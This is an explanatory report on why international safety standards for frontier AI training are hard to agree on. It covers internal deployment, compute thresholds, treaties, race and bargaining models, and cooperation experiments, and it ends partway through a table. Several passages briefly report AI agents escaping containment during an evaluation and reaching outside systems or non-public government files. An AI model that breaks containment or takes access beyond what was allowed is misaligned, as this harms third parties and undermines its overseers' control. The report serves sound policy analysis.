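# Obstacles to international agreement on safety standards for frontier AI training

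## What a common standard would cover and who would have to accept it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. Examples include the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Companies in the United States and China build most of them. Under a common safety standard, developers in several countries would accept the same requirement for training or testing these models. As of December 2026, no binding common standard for frontier training exists.

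*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) draws the three usual arguments for an international standard from treaty proposals published since 2023. First, AI hardware comes from a global supply chain, so checking compliance will probably require cooperation between countries. Second, harm from AI crosses borders. Third, states that compete without an agreement may neglect safety to keep up, though this competition is also a large part of why an agreement is hard to reach.

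### Why training is harder to regulate than a product

A model learns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes a model as a network of simple processing units, joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. During training, the network processes large amounts of text, images or other data, and whenever its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve it. A training run carries out this procedure at scale on specialised chips and produces a very large set of weights. Developers then refine the model's behaviour and skills through post-training. Since January 2025, more of the improvement has come from post-training and extra computation at the time of use than from increased size. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds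 of millions of dollars.

A state can inspect an imported car or medicine when it enters the market and refuse it if it fails, wherever it was made. A training run gives other states no such opportunity, because it needs no customer and takes place inside one company, usually in one country. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, trace the difficulty to assumptions that AI law inherited from product law: that development ends before use begins, that the danger comes from outside users, and that duties start at market entry.

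Those assumptions fit frontier AI badly because developers use their models internally, sometimes well before any release. Kwon and Casper call this internal deployment, which means making a system available only within the organisation that built it. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a model read proprietary code or launch further training runs. Internal use doesn't produce the user complaints, press coverage and outside research that follow a public release, so regulators learn what the company chooses to tell them.

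This became a practical problem in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped containment during an evaluation and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on a government health-statistics portal, though a review found that it had not accessed sensitive personal data. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that these incidents happened in testing, before the systems reached customers. Australian product rules, however strict, would therefore not have applied.

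*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer on internal deployment, concluded in April 2025 that governance of the practice appeared to be absent. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed later that year, mention internal use, but Kwon and Casper note that neither defines the words that trigger its requirements, such as "extensively". A bill introduced in the US Congress would have enforced its requirements only once a company released a system externally.

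### What a standard could fix

A standard for training could specify which models it covers, which tests they must take, what safeguards and stopping rules apply during training, and what the developer must report and to whom.

Whether a standard covers a model usually depends on a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which duties apply. Compute is measured in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold for its strictest category of general-purpose model at 10^25 FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10^26. Treaty proposals tend to set lower thresholds, and those that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed start at 10^21, 100,000 times lower than the US figure. Compute is attractive as a criterion because outsiders can measure it and it tends to rise with capability.

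Training computation is only a loose guide to capability, however. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and scores it at 126 on its index of general capability. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and scores 148. The newer model is far more capable but used just over a quarter of the computation, so a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover GPT-4 but not Kimi K2.5. Most proposals therefore include some way of revising the threshold. There is also a dispute over whether to count only the initial training or to include post-training and use as well, which matters more as more of the gains in capability come from those later stages.

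The second element, testing, centres on dangerous capabilities. A standard might require every developer above the threshold to measure whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, or help an untrained person make a biological weapon, before training continues or the model goes into use. It would also have to specify how to interpret the results. Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement over whether danger or safety must be proved. Righetti, one of the researchers they discuss, would let training go ahead until somebody shows danger, and wants tests convincing enough that a bad result would persuade policymakers to intervene, such as a randomised trial of whether novices with AI help could create a bioweapon. Miotti and Wasil, who drafted one of the treaty proposals, would instead make training wait until the developer produces affirmative evidence that the model is safe. Nobody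 currently knows how to show that with confidence, and the British government's testing institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

Safeguards and stopping rules apply during the training run. A simple safeguard would be to keep models under evaluation off the open internet. Anthropic reported in 2026 that a configuration error had given its systems internet access and that they had reached third parties' systems. A stopping rule states in advance what result halts training and who may order the halt. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would give this power to a network of national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Other proposals set a fixed ceiling. Bilge's would prohibit any development above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had already passed that ceiling,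 so the proposal would now require companies to scale back, which is much harder to ask of them than accepting a limit they have not yet reached.

The most concrete models in existing law are its reporting rules. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a serious incident, while the RAISE Act gives it 72 hours. Both require quarterly summaries of internal use. A common standard would set a single deadline and a single form. It would also need an independent way to verify what developers say, which neither state law has, according to Kwon and Casper. They compare this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data. The nearest equivalent in AI would be independent evaluation, meaning testing by people who neither work for the developer nor answer to it. Whether anyone can check a training run in another country without seeing the developer's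 secrets is a separate technical question.

### Standards, pledges, laws and treaties

The word "standard" can mean either the content of a rule or a particular kind of document. The document, called a technical standard, is a written specification of how to do something, such as how to run and record a test. Bodies like the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) produce technical standards by consensus, with industry in the lead. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) notes that these documents are mostly voluntary but can become binding if a law refers to them. Many laws work this way, stating a duty and leaving the technical detail to engineers.

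A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no court or regulator can enforce. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House text on internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the text as a path toward a standard for self-regulation, but noted that it left questions open (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). Companies can make such promises quickly and together across borders, without waiting for any legislature, but they can withdraw them just as quickly.

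A national law binds anyone within the state's jurisdiction and carries penalties. It may also cover foreign developers that want to sell in that market, which is how the EU's rules affect American companies. A treaty binds states, which must then impose the agreed duties on their own companies, normally by passing laws. A treaty on training would probably also need technical standards to specify what that legislation requires in practice. Unlike the other instruments, the treaty would create a legal obligation that each government owes to the others.

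### Whose consent matters

Very few organisations can train a frontier model, which in principle makes agreement easier than in fields like climate policy, where millions of emitters matter. The leading entries in Epoch AI's data come mostly from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and from Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek in China. A standard that these companies followed would cover most frontier models.

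Whether the Chinese companies belong on the list depends on how far behind they are. Most of them publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, and which the developer cannot recall. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since the start of the year. The newest figures are in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). On 3 December the strongest open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures depend on the date of measurement, because the lag grows until the next strong open release. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out in November.

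Open-weight models seem to be further behind on cyberattack skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch in October, measured Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had put that model's predecessor 4 to 7 months behind on AISI's own cyber tests, compared with 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged the same predecessor about equal overall to an OpenAI model released half a year earlier.

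All of these estimates could be too low. The forum analysis *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on, and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Raschka counts only models on public release, and companies may have had equally good ones in private for some time. Even so, if the gap is three months to perhaps a year and only the American closed developers accepted a standard, a company that had not accepted it could release a model of similar ability for free download within that time. The standard would still allow some months to find dangerous capabilities and prepare for them, but it could not keep those capabilities contained.

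Companies answer to the states that host them. In June 2026, the American government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. According to Biometric Update, Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all users for 18 days. A government that can do this can presumably also impose conditions on training, and it can refuse to admit foreign inspectors. The American and Chinese governments therefore have something close to a veto over any standard that requires on-site inspection, which the French and Canadian governments lack.

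Chip makers are the last party that would have to accept a standard. Training at this scale needs specialised processors from a concentrated supply chain, which makes computation easier to track and withhold than data or ideas. Chip makers could record who buys large quantities, or build in features that help inspectors. Nvidia, the dominant supplier, signed the White House text alongside the developers, but it has an interest in customers continuing to buy more chips.

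### Three ways to fall short

People who say that international AI governance has failed may have quite different things in mind, and the remedies differ accordingly.

Agreement sometimes fails because parties whose consent matters stay out. OpenAI, Anthropic and several governments support the Paris Call for AI safety and security, a November 2026 declaration, but BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta among those that have not signed. Better drafting may do little to bring them in if they expect to lose from any agreement.

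Sometimes everyone signs an agreement that requires nothing definite enough to break. A useful test is whether an outsider could name an act that would violate it. The Paris signatories promised to develop and follow common technical standards, but until those standards exist, nobody can violate that promise by training a model badly. The San Francisco Declaration, which the United States and nine other countries signed the same month, mainly concerns protecting sensitive technology and supply chains. The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026) approved of the declaration but left the work of turning such commitments into "coherent rules" for later.

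Parties can also agree to real duties and then ignore them, or agree to duties when nobody can tell whether they comply. The Paris Call includes some duties of this kind, such as allowing some independent testing and preparing ways to interrupt a model. The French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News, in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, that he had no objection to anything in the statement but that it would never work without regulators to follow up. He was making a prediction, since the text was only days old and signatories had had little opportunity to break it.

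Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. A declaration that put inspectors in data centres would have more content and a better chance of compliance, but it would probably lose some of the Paris text's signatories.

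## What models of races and bargaining predict

A government might refuse a common standard because it expects rivals to cheat or because it dislikes the terms, and a treaty that solves one problem may do nothing for the other. Economists and political scientists use game theory to distinguish these reasons. A game-theoretic model lists the parties, their choices, and what each party gets from every combination of choices. Researchers then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party can gain by changing its own choice alone. These models can show which beliefs would make refusal sensible, but they can't forecast what the American or Chinese government will do, because nobody has measured most of the quantities in them.

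### The basic race model

Much of the later work starts from *Racing to the Precipice*, a short paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference because only the winner's AI gets built.

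A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Teams' capabilities range from 0 to µ, so a larger µ means that skill matters more compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution helps a team at most as much as one extra point of capability, which rarely changes the result when µ is 10 but often does when µ is 1.

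Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. All n teams then face the same choice and choose the same safety level s. If one team reduces its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, so the expected gain is ε × se/µ. But the team also raises the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Teams keep reducing safety until the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en). The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero once µ reaches en.

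The result changes when teams know more. A team that knows only its own capability takes more precautions the stronger it is. If all the capabilities are public, only the distance between the top two teams matters. A leader that is far ahead can afford to be careful, while one with a rival close behind has to cut safety until overtaking is no longer worth the rival's while. Putting numbers into the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

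| Teams | Maximum capability µ | Enmity e | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In the model, more teams and more enmity between them make the race more dangerous, and the race is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. The one exception is that adding teams reduces the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a weak team is then unlikely to win by taking risks.

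The real number of teams depends on who is counted. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which still cites the model, also cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. But only about nine companies produce most of the leading AI models.

In all three versions of the model, the most capable team wins, so cutting corners adds danger without changing who wins. If every team took full precautions, the same team would win and nobody would be worse off. No team in this model therefore has reason to object to what a strict standard requires, and the only obstacle is the temptation to cheat once the others have complied. Armstrong and colleagues suggested agreements to move teams away from the equilibrium, along with ways of lowering enmity, such as merging projects or sharing discoveries. *Safe Transformative AI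 via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on their model to study another way of lowering enmity, a promise by firms to share very large profits.

### What rivals know about each other

A standard that includes reporting or inspection will reveal something about each side's capabilities. In the 2013 model, this is often dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, showed that this conclusion depends on assuming that the highest score always wins. In their two-state model, luck also affects who wins, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small lead improves the odds. A state whose net performance is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 62% of the time at a decisiveness of 5, 73% at 10 and over 99% at 50.

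In general, the more decisive the race, the less safe it is, because cutting safety raises a state's chance of winning by more. Openness about capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous, since states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. In one simulation with high enmity, the race was safer when rivals knew each other's capabilities than when each knew only its own, as long as decisiveness was below about 6. Above that level, shared knowledge made the race more dangerous.

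Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly. By 1961, when it learned that the Soviet Union was behind, it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. By contrast, the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, was a public demonstration by a close rival. The United States responded by speeding up its low-priority satellite programme and launched its own satellite four months later.

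These examples make the mechanism plausible but don't test it, because the researchers chose each one to fit a combination of gap and information, and because decisiveness, as they acknowledge, is hard to quantify. The missile case does suggest that an unverified boast can be worse than either secrecy or proof. For AI, this is an argument for verification, meaning a way for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement, as long as the check doesn't reveal exactly how close the race is.

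Another version of the model drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. When the loser's tests are dangerous too, each state gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, and both become less careful. This version fits AI better, since an accident like the Hugging Face breach could happen to a developer in any position in the race.

### The rival just behind

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. In their model, two states gain knowledge of a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, use a modest version that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build, which is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that waits may learn to do the same thing more safely, but its rival may get there first.

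A state that is behind holds back if it has little chance of winning even by taking risks, or if it doesn't much mind losing. It takes risks when enmity is high and its technology is good enough to win. The leader may then take more risks too, to finish before the other side causes a disaster. If such a laggard catches up, the danger falls because it can compete with a version of the technology it understands better. An experiment with human players, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), is consistent with these predictions. Chinese developers are probably closer to the capable laggard than to the one with little chance of winning, because they are months rather than years behind the American leaders.

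Their other unexpected result is that safety research can increase the total danger, an effect Stafford and colleagues call risk compensation. In a case with fairly low enmity, where the most powerful version carries more than a 20% risk of disaster at each use, neither state uses it while one is ahead in the safest equilibrium. If research cuts that risk below about 17%, both use it throughout. The effect applies mainly when states were holding back from the riskiest systems, so it is a reason for care about sharing partial safety advances, but a weak argument against sharing them between rivals who are already deploying everything they have.

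A leader can also offer knowledge in exchange for restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) describe a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, because each side loses something by breaking it. When the rewards of being first are high, whether it is self-enforcing depends on the size of the gap between leader and laggard.

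### When regulating a race helps

Some races may not need rules. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modelled a population of developers who copy whichever strategy has been most successful. Each round of development brings a small benefit, and the first developer to complete a set number of rounds gets a much larger prize. Safe developers incur an extra cost and work at speed 1. Unsafe developers work at a higher speed v but risk a setback that wipes out their gains.

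When the finish is near, the prize outweighs everything else. If skipping precautions makes work v times as fast, developers as a group do better by being safe when the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/v. But safe behaviour spreads without outside help only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3v), because a single unsafe developer among safe ones takes the whole prize. For v = 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Regulation improves the result between the two thresholds. Below 33%, enforced caution leaves developers worse off, and above 78%, self-interest is enough to keep them safe. With more developers in the race, the range where regulation helps grows and the range where developers choose safety voluntarily disappears, since one unsafe team is enough to win.

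When the end of the race is far away, income from each round matters more than the prize for winning, and developers can instead be more cautious than is best for them as a group. In those cases, less monitoring would leave them better off.

Opponents of a standard could fairly cite this work against regulating every race in the same way, but it gives less support to the view that a 33% risk is acceptable. Han and colleagues measure welfare as the racers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to everyone else. In the basic model a setback hurts only the unsafe developer, and in an extension the racers share it. A government that counted the harm to its own population would want rules at a much lower level of risk.

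### One race, several kinds of problem

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, and a 2025 RAND paper has the phrase in its title. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by breaking a pact whatever the other does, though both would rather both keep it than both break it. Whether the AI race fits this description depends on payoffs that nobody knows.

Two developers each choose whether to comply with a standard or skip it. Winning the race is worth 100. Let p be a developer's chance of winning, r the risk of a disaster and D that developer's loss if one occurs. The developer's expected payoff is (1 − r) × p × 100 − r × D. When both make the same choice, each has p = 0.5, and the risk is 0.05 if they comply and 0.4 if they skip. If only one skips, its chance of winning is 0.8, the other's is 0.2, and the risk is 0.2. The last column of the table changes only the risk when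 one developer skips, from 0.2 to 0.35. The figures are illustrative.

| Payoff to one developer | D = 50 | D = 90 | D = 150 | D = 50, riskier lone skipper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 45 | 43 | 40 | 45 |
| It skips, the rival complies | 54 | 46 | 34 | 34.5 |
| It complies, the rival skips | 6 | −2 | −14 | −4.5 |
| Both skip | 10 | −6 | −30 | 10 |
| Kind of game | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Compliance always pays | Assurance game |

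When D is 50, skipping yields more than complying, whether the other side complies (54 versus 45) or skips (10 versus 6). This is a prisoner's dilemma, as it is for any D below 70. A promise alone won't solve it, so the agreement has to lower the payoff from skipping by more than the 9 points gained against a complier, through penalties or loss of later cooperation.

When D is between 70 and 110, the developers are in a game of chicken. Each would like to be the only one to skip, but would rather comply if the other is certain to skip. The danger is that each tries to convince the other that it will skip, and both end up skipping. A small penalty would help, because at D = 90 a developer gains only 3 points by skipping when its rival complies. Above 110, each developer does better by complying whatever its rival does, so an agreement would only write down what both would do anyway.

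With the change in the last column, one reckless developer is enough to create most of the danger, so each developer now does better to comply if its rival complies and to skip if its rival skips. This makes it an assurance game for any D between 15 and 340. Confidence that the rival will comply matters more than penalties. At D = 50, a developer should comply if it thinks its rival is more than 58% likely to comply. At D = 150, 19% is enough, because being safe together is worth much more.

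A treaty could give that confidence through inspections or through a participation clause, under which obligations begin only when a stated number or set of states has joined. In a prisoner's dilemma, neither would do much to reduce the temptation to cheat unless cheating were also punished.

Which obstacle governments face depends on their beliefs about risk. Two governments with the same technology and rivalry could be in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, depending on whether they think one careless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe. Better evidence on that question could make agreement easier without changing either government's interests. Experiments suggest that groups cooperate much less when they are unsure where the danger begins.

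The evidence would also have to persuade both sides. Suppose that, with the original risks, one government puts D at 50 and the other puts it at 150. The worried government complies whatever the other does. The other then gets 54 by skipping and would get only 45 by joining a pact. It has no reason to sign unless the worried government pays it or convinces it that the danger is greater than it thinks.

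### Agreeing on the terms

The example includes only one standard, but in practice there are many, and they affect developers differently. A ban on publishing the weights of powerful models would mainly restrict the Chinese companies that release them. Giving foreign inspectors access to training runs would worry the developers with the most valuable secrets, probably the leading American companies at present. Both governments might prefer either rule to none and still fail to agree on one. Such disagreement over which standard to adopt, when each favours different parties, is called distributional conflict.

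The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued, in *Global Communications and National Power*, that the main problem in international communications was choosing a point on the Pareto frontier, the set of arrangements in which no party can do better without another doing worse, rather than escaping an outcome that all states wanted to leave. States disagreed over which point to choose, and relative power largely determined the choice. For the radio spectrum and telephone networks, where no state could get what it wanted alone, states created common rules and revised them as power shifted. Powerful states could broadcast across borders and observe other countries from satellites without consent. Where states also disagreed about basic principles, no common rules emerged.

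Frontier training resembles broadcasting in that an American or Chinese company doesn't need another country's permission to start a training run. On that basis alone, Krasner's argument would predict either no standard or one written by the strongest state. But an accident in one country could harm others, and no government can protect itself from that by acting alone, which makes the problem more like sharing the radio spectrum. Which comparison a government finds convincing will again depend on how seriously it takes the risk.

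Distributional conflict can also undo the usual remedy for cheating, which is repeated interaction. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with D at 50, a party that skips once gains 9 points, then gets 10 instead of 45 in every later round because its rival stops complying. If each disaster is treated as a loss that both parties survive, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of a further round is above about 20%. Political scientists call the expectation of continued dealings the shadow of the future, and a longer shadow makes an agreement easier to enforce.

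Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, pointed out that states have to agree on terms before they can enforce them, and that a longer future makes agreement harder. For example, suppose one possible standard gives the first party 55 points a round and the second 35, another does the reverse, and without a standard each gets 10. Accepting the worse standard now brings 35, so holding out for a round means losing 25 points. If the rival then gives in, the party that held out gets an extra 20 points in every later round. That doesn't make up for the loss if only one round remains, but over ten rounds it could add up to 200 points. Both parties can reason this way, and as long as they do, each gets only 10 points a round.

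Fearon's argument that governments bargain harder over terms they expect to last gives a reason to expect easy agreement on texts that nobody can enforce, since terms that bind nobody aren't worth a long fight. The same governments may argue for years over a treaty with inspectors, because they expect to live with it. A slow negotiation is therefore not proof of bad faith and may even mean that the parties take the result seriously. The argument also suggests that a short initial term or a fixed date for revision could help, since governments have less to gain from holding out over terms that will soon be reopened. But if the parties think the whole agreement may end at that date, the threat of losing later cooperation is weaker.

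### How many members an agreement can keep

No court or police force can compel a state to join a treaty, so each state joins only if it finds membership worthwhile. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded that such agreements often add little to what states would do without them, because states that stay out still benefit from the efforts of those that join.

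A simplified case shows how large potential gains can lead to an agreement with few members. Ten states can each spend 10 points on a precaution that gives all ten a benefit of 4. If every state did so, each would gain 30. Three members are enough to benefit from taking the precaution, because each gets 12 points for the 10 it spends. If one of them left, the other two would get only 8 each and would stop, so none of the three leaves. A fourth state has no reason to join, because it gets 12 points without spending anything and would be left with only 6 as a member, after spending 10 to get 16. The agreement therefore stays at three members, and the ten states together gain 90 points out of a possible 300.

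If the benefit is only 1.2, the effort doesn't pay until there are nine members, and all nine stay because the agreement would collapse if one left. Nearly everyone belongs, but even full cooperation would gain only 20 points in total. Many signatures can therefore be a sign that an agreement asks for or achieves little. *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett, 1998) found that the number of countries able to sustain full cooperation ranges from fewer than three for some problems to at least 200 for others.

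The small number of frontier developers makes agreement easier, but an agreement is much less useful if capable developers stay out of it. A state outside a climate agreement benefits from the members' emissions cuts without making its own, whereas a developer outside an AI standard might also overtake the members or cause the accident the standard was meant to prevent.

Members of an agreement could press outsiders to join, for example by refusing to sell them chips. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argued that a treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance, but warned that strong trade restrictions may not be credible. A restriction also hurts the country that imposes it, in this case because its chip makers lose sales, so outsiders may doubt that it will last.

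A less demanding agreement may do better over time. In *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021) assumed that members cooperate only partly, whereas earlier models assumed full cooperation among members. They found that membership can then be large and grow. For AI, this finding supports starting with modest duties that many states would fulfil, such as reporting serious incidents, but it does not show that members would later accept stricter ones.

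### Gains compared with a rival's

The models so far assume that each party cares only about its own payoff. States that fear each other also care about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with a rival. A government might reject a standard that made its country safer and richer if the standard helped a military rival more.

Even a mild concern about a rival's gains can change the problem. In the assurance game with D at 50, each developer gets 45 if both comply. If each subtracts more than about 21% of its rival's payoff from its own, skipping while the rival complies becomes attractive again, because it cuts the rival's payoff from 45 to −4.5. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma again, although the technology and its risks are the same. If each subtracts all of its rival's payoff, complying together and skipping together are both worth zero, so there is no reason to negotiate.

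Concern about relative gains resembles enmity in the race models, since both make a rival's success count as a loss. It matters most when two states dominate, as the United States and China do in frontier AI, because each can treat the other's loss as its own advantage. Among several comparable powers, two that refused a beneficial deal with each other would fall behind the rest. The concern is also weaker for knowledge that gives a rival little military advantage, such as how to keep a model from escaping during a test, than for knowledge that gives it a lot, such as how to train a better model.

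### How far the assumptions hold

In the basic race model, the first team to finish takes the only prize. Leads in AI have so far been short, and companies that fell behind have kept competing. If this continues, the parties face repeated rounds and can punish cheating in later ones.

Governments' conduct depends on what they believe the next lead in AI will bring. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. A government that believes this has little reason to fear losing cooperation later, because it doesn't expect any later round to matter. The same belief makes the race more decisive and so more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore warn that unfounded talk of rapid, certain progress can add to the risk.

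The models also assume that safety precautions slow development. This is true of some, such as waiting for an outside evaluator to finish before training continues. It is less true of others, such as making sure a system follows its instructions, since a system that ignores them is a poor product as well as a dangerous one. A reader commenting on *AI arms race*, a discussion page on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that developers may need some kinds of safety for their systems to work in the real world at all.

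The strength of the dilemma depends heavily on how much skipping precautions improves a developer's chance of winning. In the worked example with the original risks, a developer that skips them alone raises its chance from 50% to 80%. If skipping raised it only to 60%, complying would be the better choice for any D above about 3, and the dilemma would nearly vanish. Developers will take profitable precautions without a treaty, so the hard negotiation is over the ones that slow them down. Negotiators would learn more from measuring how much delay each of those causes than from a general argument about whether safety and progress conflict.

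Most of these models treat each competitor as a single actor, either a team or a state. But the American side consists of a government and at least five companies that compete with one another, so the number of racers is uncertain even when everybody agrees on the facts. In the 2013 model, with µ and enmity both at 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, the chance of disaster is 50% with two national teams and 89% with nine separate companies.

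A company and its government may also value a disaster differently. Shareholders can lose only what the company is worth, while the government is responsible for harm to a whole population. A company could therefore put D at 50 and face a prisoner's dilemma, while its government puts D at 150 and would comply whatever any rival did. The government would then have a reason to regulate its own companies without waiting for a treaty. If the government also puts D below 70, or cares mainly about its position against a rival state, it has the same incentive as the company not to comply, and will want to know what the other side is doing before it acts.

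## What experiments, war games and surveys show

Game theory can show what a government should do if it expects a rival to cheat, but not whether people would reason that way. Researchers have looked for evidence by paying volunteers to play simplified versions of the problem and by asking experts to act out a crisis. Pollsters have asked the public whether it wants limits on AI. None of this evidence comes from governments negotiating over AI, so its value depends on how closely each study resembles the situation governments face.

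### Cooperating against an unknown danger

Much of the relevant laboratory work concerns climate change, where countries risk crossing a tipping point that would harm all of them. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) turned this risk into a game. At the University of Magdeburg in Germany, 500 students played it for real money in anonymous groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to ten poker chips that cost €0.10 each and up to ten more that cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group contributed fewer chips than a threshold number, each player lost €15.

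For ten of the groups, the threshold was 150 chips, and the players knew it. Each player had to give about 15 chips on average, so the cheap ones weren't enough. If everyone gave a fair share, each player would finish with €32.50, compared with €16 if nobody gave anything. The other groups knew only that a computer would pick the threshold at random from a range centred on 150, after they had made their choices. All players first proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

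Eight of the ten groups that knew the threshold avoided the catastrophe. When groups knew only that the threshold was between 145 and 155, four gave enough to be certain of safety and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. None of the 30 groups with a wider range reached safety, even though the narrowest of those ranges was only 140 to 160. When the range was 100 to 200, most players gave either nothing or only their ten cheap chips.

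Contributions collapse suddenly because an extra expensive chip stops being worth its cost to the buyer once the threshold is too uncertain. The chip costs €0.95, after the €0.05 it pays back. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of width w, an extra chip within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/w, which is worth €15/w to the buyer. For a width of 10 this is €1.50, so the chip is worth buying if the others do their share. For a width of 20 it is €0.75, so a selfish player stops buying. The two sides balance at a width of 15.8. But the chip protects all ten players, so the group would gain from paying for complete safety in every version. A small change in what the players know can therefore turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

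Uncertainty about the threshold also makes pledges less reliable. When players knew the threshold, 98% gave at least what they had pledged. When they knew only a range, this fell to 80% for the narrowest range, 55% for the next and 18% for the widest. In a questionnaire afterwards, players with a known threshold or the narrowest range said they had mainly used pledges to signal what they intended to give, while the rest said they had mainly used them to get others to give more. Voluntary commitments on AI could have the same weakness, since a developer that expects others to cut corners can still gain by promising caution and hoping that they follow.

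Barrett and Dannenberg's players chose only once, whereas governments can watch each other and respond. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 240 people in Australia played ten rounds in groups of six and saw everyone's contributions after each round. Players started with $40 each and lost 90% of whatever they had left if their group missed its target. Uncertainty about the threshold still did a lot of harm to cooperation. The same researchers then varied the cost of safety in an experiment with 750 online volunteers, setting the target at either half or three-quarters of the group's money (*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*).

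| Experiment | Players per group | Danger point | Groups that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
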